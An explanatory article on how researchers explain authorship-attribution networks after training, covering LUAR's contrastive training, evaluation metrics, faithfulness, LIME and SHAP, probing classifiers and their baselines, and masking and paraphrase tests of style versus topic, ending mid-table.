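# Explaining a neural network's decisions after training by analysing its hidden representations, with authorship attribution as the main case

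## What is being explained, and what counts as an explanation?

A neural network that processes text converts each text into a list of numbers, called a latent representation or embedding, and computes its output from that list. The numbers have no labels, so reading them does not show a person why the network gave a particular output. Researchers have built several kinds of tool that analyse a trained network's representations and explain its decisions in terms a person can follow. These explanations are called post-hoc because a separate procedure produces them after training, without changing the network. The main open question is whether they accurately describe how the network makes its decisions or are only plausible.

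Authorship analysis is a useful place to study that question. For most of the field's history, researchers used features anyone can count, such as commas, prepositions and common function words ("the", "of", "but"). Neural networks are now usually more accurate, and *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2026), a survey of the literature up to September 2026, describes learned representations of authors as the default in new work. Because both kinds of system do the same task, one can ask what explaining a neural network after training adds to what a system built on countable features offers from the start.

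The task has two main forms. In attribution, the system picks the author of a text from a set of candidates, and some versions also allow the answer "none of these". In verification, it decides whether two texts share an author. Papers use these terms differently. Setzu, Corbara and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Authorship Identification in Cultural Heritage Applications*, use "verification" for deciding whether one named person wrote a text, and call the comparison of two texts "same-authorship verification". Alshomary, Ri and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution*, use "attribution" for predicting how likely it is that two documents share an author. A system that scores pairs can do both tasks, since one can compare a disputed text with a sample from each candidate and choose the candidate with the highest score.

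### From a text to a vector

LUAR, introduced in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021), is a widely used network of this kind. It takes a collection of texts by one person, such as a run of Reddit comments, and returns 512 numbers. During training it takes an excerpt of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each of up to 16 texts. A pretrained sentence encoder turns each excerpt into 768 numbers. The next layer mixes information between the excerpts and keeps the largest value at each position, and the last layer compresses the result to 512 numbers.

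The training data contain no descriptions of style, only author labels. Each training step draws 128 authors at random and two collections by each, which makes 256 collections. For any one of them there is a single partner by the same author and 254 collections by other people. The network earns a high score when the partner's vector lies closer than the rest. For a collection $i$ with partner $j$, the quantity to maximise is

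$$\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

where $z$ is a collection's vector scaled to length 1 and $k$ runs over all the other collections, the partner included. The fraction approaches 1 as the partner pulls ahead of the field. Rivera Soto and colleagues set the constant $\tau$, the temperature, to 0.01, which makes small differences count heavily: a partner that leads a rival by 0.1 in similarity gets about 22,000 times the rival's weight in the sum. Training repeats this step with fresh authors and adjusts the network each time, so that texts by one author move together and texts by different authors move apart. This is contrastive training. For the release of LUAR in common use, *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) puts the training data at over 300 million Reddit comments by one million users.

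Any feature that distinguishes authors in the training data will help the network, such as how they use commas or how often they write about cars. Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, point out that training on a diverse set of authors favours features that stay constant across a person's writing, but does not guarantee that those features are stylistic. Rivera Soto and colleagues concede that the network finds its own features and does not provide a list of them.

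### From two vectors to a verdict

To compare two texts, LUAR's users compute the cosine similarity of their vectors, which measures how nearly the vectors point the same way:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

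As a simplified example, suppose each text is represented by three numbers instead of 512. Let text A have the vector (2, 1, 2), text B (1, 2, 2) and text C (2, −2, 1). Each vector has length 3, because its squares add up to 9. Multiplying the vectors for A and B number by number gives 2, 2 and 4, which sum to 8. Dividing by the product of the two lengths, 3 × 3 = 9, gives a similarity of 0.89. For A and C, the products are 4, −2 and 2, which sum to 4, so the similarity is 4/9, or 0.44. With a threshold of 0.735, A and B are judged to have the same author, and A and C different authors.

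That threshold comes from Amazon reviews of about 700 words each, on which Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, ran six authorship models. A version of LUAR separated authors best. Converted from cosine distance (1 minus the similarity), their figures give an average similarity of 0.80 for two reviews by the same person and 0.63 for two by different people, with the best dividing line at 0.735. On blog posts, *PersonalBench* (2026) found averages of 0.76 and 0.63. A threshold tuned on the Amazon reviews would probably reject many same-author pairs of blog posts, so each corpus needs its own threshold. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* uses the median of all pairwise distances in the training texts, which is sensible if same-author and different-author pairs are about equally common there.

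The last step of the computation can be inspected, but it explains very little. Of the 8 that A and B scored before division, the third position contributed 4 and the others 2 each. This accounts exactly for the 0.89, but no one knows what the third position stands for. Wang and colleagues make the general point that a single coordinate has no assigned meaning, nor does a vector's length or direction, and that a vector is informative only in relation to other vectors. Shuffling the positions in the same way for every text would leave all the similarities unchanged. The methods that analyse latent representations are attempts to recover some meaning from vectors like these.

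### How researchers score the verdicts

Four scores recur in this literature. The area under the curve, or AUC, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of same-author pairs that the system accepts against the share of different-author pairs that it wrongly accepts, across all thresholds. The area below it equals the chance that a randomly chosen same-author pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-author pair, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Gupta and Ishihara measured an AUC of 0.96 for LUAR. On the blog posts of *PersonalBench*, the AUC was 0.76 when comparing single posts and 0.96 when pooling five, so the score depends heavily on the amount of text.

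The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of different-author pairs wrongly accepted equals the share of same-author pairs wrongly rejected, so lower is better. Average precision measures how well the system's scores rank same-author pairs above different-author pairs. At each same-author pair in the ranking, one calculates the share of pairs up to and including that one that are same-author pairs, then averages these shares.

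On a collection of posts from online forums, Alshomary and colleagues measured an equal error rate of 0.06 for LUAR and an average precision of 0.49. The first figure looks excellent and the second mediocre, but both can describe one system if same-author pairs are rare. If 50 of 1,000 pairs share an author, a system that misjudges 6% of same-author pairs and 6% of different-author pairs would accept 47 of the 50 same-author pairs and 57 of the 950 different-author pairs, so fewer than half of its "same author" verdicts would be correct. Average precision is therefore the more useful measure for someone who plans to search a large population for the writer of an anonymous letter.

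F1 combines precision, the share of positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that the system finds. It is twice their product divided by their sum. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when positive cases are rare. If few of the texts are Dante's, for example, a system that always answers "not Dante" will be accurate, but its F1 will be zero. When Setzu and colleagues trained two classifiers to recognise Dante's Latin prose, both had an accuracy of 0.985, but their F1 scores were 0.894 and 0.900.

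### Why a verdict needs reasons

Forensic linguists draw on authorship systems when they testify in criminal and civil trials, but a similarity score of 0.80 gives a court little to examine. Setzu and colleagues argue that the judge and jurors must be able to form their own opinion of the system's output, and that to do so they need to know what led to it. Scholars also need reasons. A philologist who has spent years on the Epistle to Cangrande, a medieval Latin letter whose traditional attribution to Dante is disputed, will not defer to a bare number and will want to check that the system responded to style rather than subject matter. Scholars can judge things the program cannot, such as whether Dante could have known the facts in the letter, but no reader would have the patience to count the thousands of small frequencies it compares. An explanation may therefore be useful in itself, because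 it can point scholars to a habit of the author's that no reader had noticed.

The reason for a score can change what the score means. Gupta and Ishihara asked six language models to imitate individual reviewers and used LUAR's distances to judge the results. Gemini 3 Pro seemed the best mimic, but a check for overlapping text showed that it had copied sentences and phrases from the reviewers' samples far more than human authors repeat themselves. A forensic analyst who saw only the distances might have attributed them to a shared style.

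### Kinds of explanation

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) divides the field into two camps. The intrinsic camp holds that only a model designed to be explained can be explained, so it builds models whose structure is itself the explanation, such as a decision tree or a weighted sum of readable features. The post-hoc camp holds that black boxes can also be explained, though this may be hard, and values methods that work on whatever model people already use. Madsen and colleagues cite Rudin for the intrinsic side, who regards black boxes as too risky for serious decisions because no one can guarantee the explanations. The post-hoc side can reply that industry mostly buys general-purpose models and asks for explanations later.

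Calling a model intrinsically interpretable does not guarantee that its explanations are faithful, though. Attention weights, which set how much each internal vector contributes to a sum in some networks, do not necessarily show which words mattered, although they were once treated as a built-in explanation of this. Earlier layers may have mixed the words together before the weights are applied, so a high weight on the fifth vector need not mean that the fifth word was important. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, conclude that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" should be tested like any other.

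An explanation can also be local, accounting for one output, or global, accounting for the model's behaviour in general. A classifier that Setzu and colleagues trained on pairs of medieval Latin texts can be explained both ways. It computes a weighted sum of the differences between the two texts in how much they use each short letter sequence. The largest weight in absolute value, −4.8, belongs to "ae", so a big difference in the use of "ae" pushes the verdict towards "different authors". This is a global explanation, and it makes historical sense because medieval scholars were moving from the old spelling "ae" to plain "e", and individuals differed in which they used. The weight multiplied by the difference found in one particular pair is part of a local explanation for that pair. According to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), work on language tends to favour local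 explanations, because single predictions are easier to inspect, and most techniques for large language models are post-hoc.

### Faithful, plausible, traceable

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often fail to distinguish the two. An invented case from authorship attribution shows why the distinction matters.

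Suppose a network gives two anonymous reviews of espresso machines a similarity score of 0.80, and an explanation tool attributes the score to both writers avoiding commas and starting sentences with "And". A reader finds these habits in the reviews and accepts the verdict that they share an author. Now suppose the score barely moves when someone adds commas and deletes every "And", but falls to 0.60 when someone changes the topic of one review to hiking boots and leaves the grammar alone. The network was responding to the shared topic, so the explanation described the texts accurately but misidentified what produced the score. The verdict might still be correct, which would make this error harder to notice.

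Wang's survey cites a model that used only content words and reached an AUC of 0.95 on a benchmark labelled as one where topic would not help. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that does not match the model's reasoning. They suggest that this combination of persuasive and unfaithful may be worse than any other, because the judge will act on the explanation.

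Asking people whether an explanation seems right can therefore only measure plausibility, because if they could tell how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, because it simplifies the model, and they want researchers to measure faithfulness as a matter of degree. Researchers have not yet settled how to do that. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that the available tests are proxies with different assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

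In *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification*, Zeng, Alipoormolabashi and colleagues (2025) also require the features in an explanation to be traceable, meaning that one can recompute a feature's value from the text and point to the places that produced it. Comma frequency is traceable because anyone can count the commas and divide by the length of the text. Formality is not, because two careful readers can disagree about how formal a paragraph is, and no count will settle the disagreement. In one of the paper's examples, both texts lay 1.7 standard deviations below the average for commas. A reader can confirm that neither text contains a comma, but reproducing the 1.7 also requires the background texts that supplied the average. An explanation can use traceable features and still be unfaithful, as with the espresso reviews, where the missing commas were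 traceable but had nothing to do with the score.

### LIME and SHAP

The best-known general-purpose tools for local explanation score the parts of an input by importance. LIME, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, makes many altered copies of a text, usually by deleting words, and records how the classifier's confidence changes. It then fits a small weighted sum to those results, giving more influence to the copies closest to the original, and presents the weights as the explanation. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that repeated runs of LIME can give different answers. SHAP also alters the features and records the output, but it credits each feature with its average effect over the possible combinations of the others. The number of combinations doubles with every added feature, and twenty words allow more than a million, so on text SHAP has to work from a random sample.

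LIME and SHAP suit authorship attribution poorly, mostly because of the task itself. In a film review, the word "dreadful" explains much of a negative rating. Authorship evidence may lie in syntax or in how an argument is laid out, and Alshomary and colleagues point out that scores for single tokens are hard to translate into such features. Setzu and colleagues also note that a verdict usually rests on a great many features that each contribute a little. Their Latin classifier used 1,000 letter sequences. When they took its ten most extreme weights and worked out local explanations for four pairs of texts, many of the features did not occur in the texts, and the rest pointed in directions that did not match the verdicts. A scholar who saw only those ten would have misunderstood the classifier, even though every number was correct. LIME and SHAP are still the usual choice. *Bridging Behavioral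 Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (2026), a survey of systems that identify programmers from their code, found that few studies explained their verdicts, and that those that did relied chiefly on these two.

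## How does a probing classifier show what a representation contains?

Unlike LIME and SHAP, probing examines the vectors a model computes between its input and its output. A researcher chooses a property of texts, such as whether the writer uses parentheses, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict it from those vectors alone. If the probe predicts well on texts outside its training data, the property is decodable, meaning the vectors contain enough information to recover it.

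### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an authorship model such as LUAR encodes whether a text contains parentheses. The researcher freezes the model's weights, runs a few thousand texts through it, and saves the vector that one chosen layer computes for each text (called a hidden state if the layer is an inner one). A separate program labels each text 1 if it contains a parenthesis and 0 if it does not. The researcher trains the probe on the saved vectors and these labels, without giving it the texts, and then compares its predictions with the labels on held-out texts.

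The usual probe is linear:

$$\hat{y} = \operatorname{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, and each label has a row of weights in $W$ and a constant in $b$. Multiplying $h$ by $W$ and adding $b$ gives each label a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For example, suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, (2, −1), the weights are (1.5, 0.5) for "parenthesis" and (0, 0) for "none", and both constants are 0. The scores are then 2.5 and 0, so the probability of a parenthesis is 0.92. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels.

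Alain and Bengio (2016) named these classifiers "probes" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, traces the idea to two studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate probe at each layer of image-recognition networks to predict the network's own output classes. In one of these networks, ResNet-50, the probe error was 0.99 on the raw pixels, 0.94 after the first block of layers and 0.31 after the last. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe takes a reading at one place in the network without influencing it.

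They kept the probes linear for two reasons. The last layer of a classifier is itself linear, so the earlier layers have to arrange the data in a way that a linear rule can separate, and a linear probe measures how separable the data is at a given layer. Training a linear probe also has a single best solution, so the result does not depend on the probe's initial weights. Later researchers added that a simple probe can do little computing of its own. Setzu and colleagues rely on this when they assume that the main model must have encoded any feature that a simple probe can find.

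The falling error in ResNet-50 means that information is easier to extract from deeper layers, not that they contain more of it. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so it can lose information but not add any. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion. The image file printed as a page of raw digits contains at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture would let someone recognise the lion quickly enough to react.

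### When the probe does the work

Belinkov asks how to interpret a probe's score of 87.8, which means little without a comparison. If 85% of the texts have the same label, a probe that always predicts that label will score 85. An untrained network is another useful baseline, because even random layers can transform data in ways that help a probe. On a standard set of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of an untrained network.

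Another problem is that the probe itself learns. With enough examples and capacity, it may learn to work out the property from whatever information the vectors contain, and its score then reflects the probe more than the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on its sentence. They used 45 tags and about 40,000 training sentences. They then built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that if "cat" was assigned "adverb", it counted as an adverb in every sentence.

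The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can only predict them by identifying each word from its vector and memorising the word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random tags. They compared linear probes with multilayer probes, which pass the vector through one or more hidden layers before predicting a tag.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
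|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large multilayer one raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. The large probe's 97.3 on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about what ELMo's representations contain, since the same probe does almost as well on random labels. Most of the large probe's capacity is also unnecessary, because cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably help.

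The probes also made different errors. The large probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the large probe made this distinction itself by combining separate signs that a word was plural and that it was a proper noun.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may not mean that it represents parts of speech better. Words are easier to recognise in that layer, and since most words nearly always have the same part of speech, the probe can often predict the part of speech by recognising the word. When Hewitt and Liang replaced both layers with an untrained network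 on top of ELMo's basic word vectors, the linear probe's accuracy still reached 96.3.

Control tasks also have problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses a prompt instead of an added classifier to extract the property from a language model. It reports 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.8 points below the accuracy on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made prompting the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that representations contain nothing relevant to random labels. That assumption does look too strong, because each random label belongs to a word, so a representation that makes words easy to recognise will help the probe predict the labels.

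### How easily can the property be extracted?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes altogether. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the representation $R$ reduces uncertainty about the property $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. Any probe's estimate of the remaining uncertainty is, in expectation, too high. A better probe gives a closer estimate, so on this definition one should always use the most accurate probe available. The definition also removes the distinction between the representation encoding the property and the probe learning it.

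Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, by this argument, the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does if no two sentences produce the same vectors, because one could in principle work back from the vectors to the sentence. Much the same would hold for authorship models if no two texts share a vector. The vector would then contain the number of commas simply because the text does, and a powerful enough probe could find it whether or not training had made the model sensitive to commas. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers need a better definition of ease of extraction.

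In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. This is 0.014 bits if the probe gives the label a probability of 99%, 1 bit at 50%, and 6.6 bits at 1%. Bob does not start with the probe, however, so the total must also include the bits needed to get the probe to him.

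One way to cover that cost is the online code. Alice sends a small first batch of labels without using any probe. She and Bob each train the same probe on that batch, and she uses it to send the next, larger batch cheaply. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With $K$ possible labels, $B$ batches and $n_1$ labels in the first batch, the total is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{batch } b} -\log_2 p_{b-1}(y_j \mid h_j)$$

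where $h_j$ is a hidden state, $y_j$ is its label and $p_{b-1}$ is the probe trained on all the batches before batch $b$. Voita and Titov began with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount each time. If the vectors display a property plainly, a few examples are enough to learn it and the later batches cost little. If the probe has to memorise the labels word by word, it keeps meeting words it has not seen, and the bill stays high. In their other version, the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights outright, so a complicated probe costs more than a simple one.

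They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large multilayer probe. On ELMo's lowest layer, where a word's vector does not yet depend on its sentence, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%). Judged by accuracy alone, the layer would seem to encode the random tags better. The variational code gave the sensible result, with the real tags taking 163 kilobits and the random ones 267. (Without any probe, sending the tags would take about 5,100 kilobits.) Training with this code also removes unneeded units. The probe for the real tags kept 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers, while the one for the random tags kept 214 and 137. In eight of ten versions of the probe, accuracy on this layer was higher for the random tags, but their code was never shorter.

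Code length also separates trained models from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does, so it is more informative about what training has done to a model. In a second set of experiments, a probe for parts of speech scored 97.8% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 95.7% on a version with random weights. The online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits, respectively. Accuracy was therefore only about two points lower with random weights, while the code was about 50% longer.

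### Reversing the direction

A good probe score does not show how large a part the property plays in the representation. Some questions don't require knowing this. If the concern is that a speech model stores who is speaking, which would be a privacy risk, it is enough to show that the speaker's identity can be decoded. But Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Decodability* that one cannot compare scores for different properties. They probed wav2vec2, a network that processes recorded speech, and could identify the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer and with every label counting equally. The higher score does not show that the speaker's identity plays a larger part in the representation, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and in their number of labels.

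Their encoding probe works in the opposite direction. It takes readable features as input and tries to rebuild the hidden state from them, using ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights. The score is the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the hidden states that the fit fails to reproduce:

$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

$SS_{\text{res}}$ is the sum of the squared errors, and $SS_{\text{tot}}$ is the sum of the squared distances from the average hidden state. Shen and colleagues first fit all the features together, then remove one group at a time and fit again. If 40% of the variance is unexplained with all the features and 45% without grammar, only grammar explains that extra 5%. This method also accounts for overlap between features. An ordinary probe may predict a word's part of speech merely by recognising the word, but the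 encoding probe attributes nothing to grammar that word identity already explains.

In the basic version of wav2vec2, the speaker's identity was easier to decode than the speech sounds, but removing it raised the unexplained variance less than removing the sounds did. Shen and colleagues then trained a version to recognise speakers, which makes it a spoken counterpart of an authorship model. In its top layers, the speaker's identity accounted for nearly everything, and removing the speech sounds made almost no difference. An ordinary probe could still decode the sounds from those layers with fair accuracy. A probe can therefore decode a property that makes up a negligible part of the representation.

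The encoding probe also showed that BERT, a widely used text model, represents grammar in addition to word identity, because removing either one increased the unexplained variance.

The size of a feature's measured contribution depends partly on how many numbers describe the feature. Shen and colleagues described each word with 100 numbers, and when they compressed these to 25, the words' contribution fell to about 57% of its original size. They therefore trusted comparisons of one feature across several models more than rankings of different features within one model. Like ordinary probes, the method finds statistical associations but can't show whether the model uses a property, which requires intervening on the model.

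### Probing a model of medieval Latin authorship

Setzu and colleagues applied ordinary probes to authorship attribution. Their main model was a version of RoBERTa, a text network similar to BERT, already trained on a large amount of Latin. They trained it further to attribute passages to one of five medieval authors: Dante, Giovanni Boccaccio, Pier della Vigna, Benvenuto da Imola and Dante's son Pietro Alighieri. The corpus had 2,729 passages of ten sentences each. They held out a tenth of the passages for testing, and the model attributed 97.8% of those correctly.

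They split the other nine tenths again, using 90% to train each probe and 10%, about 246 passages, to test it. The probe was a logistic regression, a linear probe of the kind described above. They chose it because the part of RoBERTa that predicts the author from the hidden state is about equally simple, and because a more complex probe might memorise surface patterns. They looked for five properties.

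| Property | How each passage got its label | Number of labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech chains | A tagger checks for a given run of five tags, such as adjective, noun, noun, adjective, noun | 2 (present or absent) | 0.84–0.90 |
| Syllable-quantity chains | A scanner marks syllables as long or short and checks for a given run of ten or eleven | 2 (present or absent) | 0.60–0.67 |
| Word lengths | A clustering program groups passages by their mix of short and long words | 6 | 0.49 |
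| Function words | The same program groups passages by how often they use 80 common words, such as *et*, *in* and *non* | 6 | 0.62 |
| Genre | The passage comes from the collection of letters or from the collection of other works | 2 | 0.98 |

Setzu and colleagues tested the five chains of each kind that best distinguish the authors. They read the results as evidence that the model had learned from syntax, encoded some information about syllable quantity and clearly encoded genre. Because of the genre result, they warned scholars that the model might be using genre when it should use style. The model apparently did not encode word lengths, which they suggest is because authors with similar backgrounds may have similar vocabularies.

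These readings are hard to assess because Setzu and colleagues report no baseline for any of the probes. They do not say how well a probe would do if it always predicted the most common label, or how well it would do on the Latin model before the authorship training or on a control task. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat control-task baselines and repeated runs on different splits of the data as standard parts of a probing study.

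The baseline of always giving the most common label could matter a great deal for the chains. In all the probe results, recall equals accuracy, which indicates that the scores are averages weighted by how common each label is. If a chain of tags occurs in only 10% of passages, a probe that always answers "absent" would have a weighted F1 of 0.85, which is inside the range that Setzu and colleagues report for syntax. Their probes did more than give a constant answer, because their precision is higher than their recall, and a constant answer would make precision lower than recall. But we cannot tell how much more they did without knowing how many passages contain each chain.

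The syllable results are less certain. With about 246 test passages, an accuracy of 0.60 has a margin of error of roughly 0.06. If 60% of the passages had the same label, always guessing that label would also score 0.60, so the weakest of these probes might not have detected any syllable information.

The missing baselines also make the ranking of the properties unreliable. If the labels are equally common, guessing has an accuracy of 0.50 with two labels and 0.17 with six. On that assumption, the word-length probe did almost three times as well as guessing, and the weakest syllable probe only 1.2 times as well, yet Setzu and colleagues credit the model with capturing syllable quantity but not word length. Barez and colleagues caution against concluding from a low score that a property is absent. Here the labels may partly explain the low score, since the clustering program divides a continuous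 range of habits into six groups, and passages near a border could fall on either side.

The most serious gap is that a probe could recognise who wrote a passage and infer the property from that. The model was trained to separate five authors, so its hidden states should reveal the author, especially as the probes' test passages all come from the model's own training data. Genre is the clearest case, because only Dante and Boccaccio appear in both collections. Pier della Vigna appears only among the letters, and Benvenuto and Pietro only among the other works. Recognising any of these three is enough to identify the genre, and much of the genre probe's 0.98 may come from this. The part-of-speech chains have a similar problem, because Setzu and colleagues chose them for how well they distinguish the authors.

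Hewitt and Liang's control task does not transfer directly to this situation. Belinkov notes that it tests whether a probe has memorised individual words, and that it is unclear how to extend it to properties of whole sentences, let alone passages. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, suggests a way. Its probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will succeed when researchers patch them into the model. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position.

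The paper compares each probe with two controls. In one, every position has a fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting the position. In the other, the experimenters shuffle the real labels, but only among states at the same position. At the layers the paper focuses on, all 50 probes trained on the real labels beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

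For the Latin model, one would use the author instead of the position. If a probe could predict a random label fixed for each author as well as it predicts genre, author identity alone could explain its success with genre. If it predicted the real genre labels better than labels shuffled among passages by the same author, the hidden states would contain information about genre itself. An encoding probe with the author among its features would be another check. None of these checks requires retraining the model.

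### Properties that no one has thought of

A probe can only detect a property that the researcher has named in advance. Belinkov considers this limit inherent in the method and notes that researchers usually pick a property that already seems relevant, which can bias their conclusions. Probes also need labelled texts, and existing sets cover a limited range of properties and are often in English. Setzu and colleagues add that their kind of probe works only for features that a program can extract, unless people label the passages by hand. A scholar of Dante might care more about how a letter builds its argument than about sequences of adjectives and nouns, but no tagger marks arguments. When a program does supply the labels, the probe learns to reproduce the program's mistakes as well as its correct labels.

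Setzu and colleagues propose that scholars suggest features to probe as they work with the system, which would extend the search to any feature a specialist can name and a program can count. The search would still miss patterns that the network has learned but no reader has noticed. The encoding probe can at least indicate how much is missing. If all the listed features together leave half of the variance in the representation unexplained, the rest comes from properties that nobody listed, or from listed ones that the model represents in a way a linear fit cannot capture.

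## Do authorship models represent style or topic?

People often return to the same subjects, so an authorship model can score well by recognising what each person writes about. A style-based explanation of its decisions would then be unfaithful, as with the espresso reviews. The genre probe on medieval Latin raised a similar worry.

Wang's survey gives the example of a film-review site where one user writes only about action films. A model may link that user to action-film vocabulary so strongly that it learns nothing about the user's style and fails when the user writes about something else. Restricting a system to function words reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In Greek newspaper articles by two authors, Mikros and Argiri found that topic affected four of ten frequent function words. When they kept only 22 topic-neutral measures, topic classification accuracy fell from 79.5%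 to chance, while author classification accuracy fell only from 96% to 93%.

Terreau, Gourru and Velcin (2021), in *Writing Style Author Embedding Evaluation*, illustrate the difference between style and content with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one short story in 99 ways. Such material is rare, so researchers alter texts, or choose pairs of texts, to vary either style or content while keeping the other roughly fixed.

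### Hiding the content words

Wang and colleagues trained LUAR-type models on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and fan fiction. To test a model, they gave it 16 pieces by one author and had it rank a large pool of other collections by similarity to those pieces. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the right author's collection. The score is 1 if the right author always comes first and 0.1 if always tenth. The Reddit test set had about 121,000 authors, so a random ranking would score about 0.0001.

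They then trained new models on texts with the content words replaced by a mask. The lighter version masked only nouns, and the heavier one also masked main verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so that "The old dog barked loudly at me" would keep only "The", "at" and "me". A variant masked the same share of words but chose words frequent in one text and rare elsewhere, which tend to be topic words. The test texts were always unmasked. The scores below are for this variant, with each model tested on the kind of text it was trained on.

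| Texts | Nothing masked | About 17% masked | About 44% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.360 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.615 |
| Fan fiction | 0.434 | 0.416 | 0.306 |
| Weibo posts (Chinese) | 0.559 | 0.537 | 0.434 |

On Reddit and Amazon, hiding nearly half of the words made almost no difference to the scores. Scores fell by 29% on fan fiction and 22% on Weibo.

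The Reddit and Amazon results show that a model can identify authors with little access to content words, but the ordinary model saw those words in training and may still rely on them. Wang's survey reports an experiment by Zhu and Jurgens, also on Amazon reviews, in which a model that used only content words reached an F1 of 0.795, against 0.786 for one trained with content words masked. Content words and the remaining words are each enough to do the task on such data, so removing one kind can't show which kind the full model relies on.

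One result does suggest that an ordinary model was using content. Wang and colleagues trained a model on fan fiction with only the proper nouns masked, and it outperformed the model trained on the unmasked fan fiction on all three kinds of text. About 35% of the nouns in fan fiction are proper nouns, compared with 20–22% in the other two collections. The unmasked model had probably learned to rely on names of characters and places, which don't help identify who wrote a product review.

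### Paraphrasing the texts

Wang and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, which removes style and keeps content. They paraphrased the query texts automatically, kept the eight of each author's 16 pieces whose meaning changed least, and repeated the search. For comparison, they used SBERT, a general sentence encoder that mainly represents meaning.

| Texts | Model | Original | Paraphrased | Share of score lost |
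|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | LUAR type | 0.263 | 0.026 | 90% |
| Reddit | SBERT | 0.043 | 0.026 | 40% |
| Amazon reviews | LUAR type | 0.266 | 0.025 | 91% |
| Amazon reviews | SBERT | 0.165 | 0.069 | 58% |
| Fan fiction | LUAR type | 0.325 | 0.139 | 57% |
| Fan fiction | SBERT | 0.203 | 0.167 | 18% |

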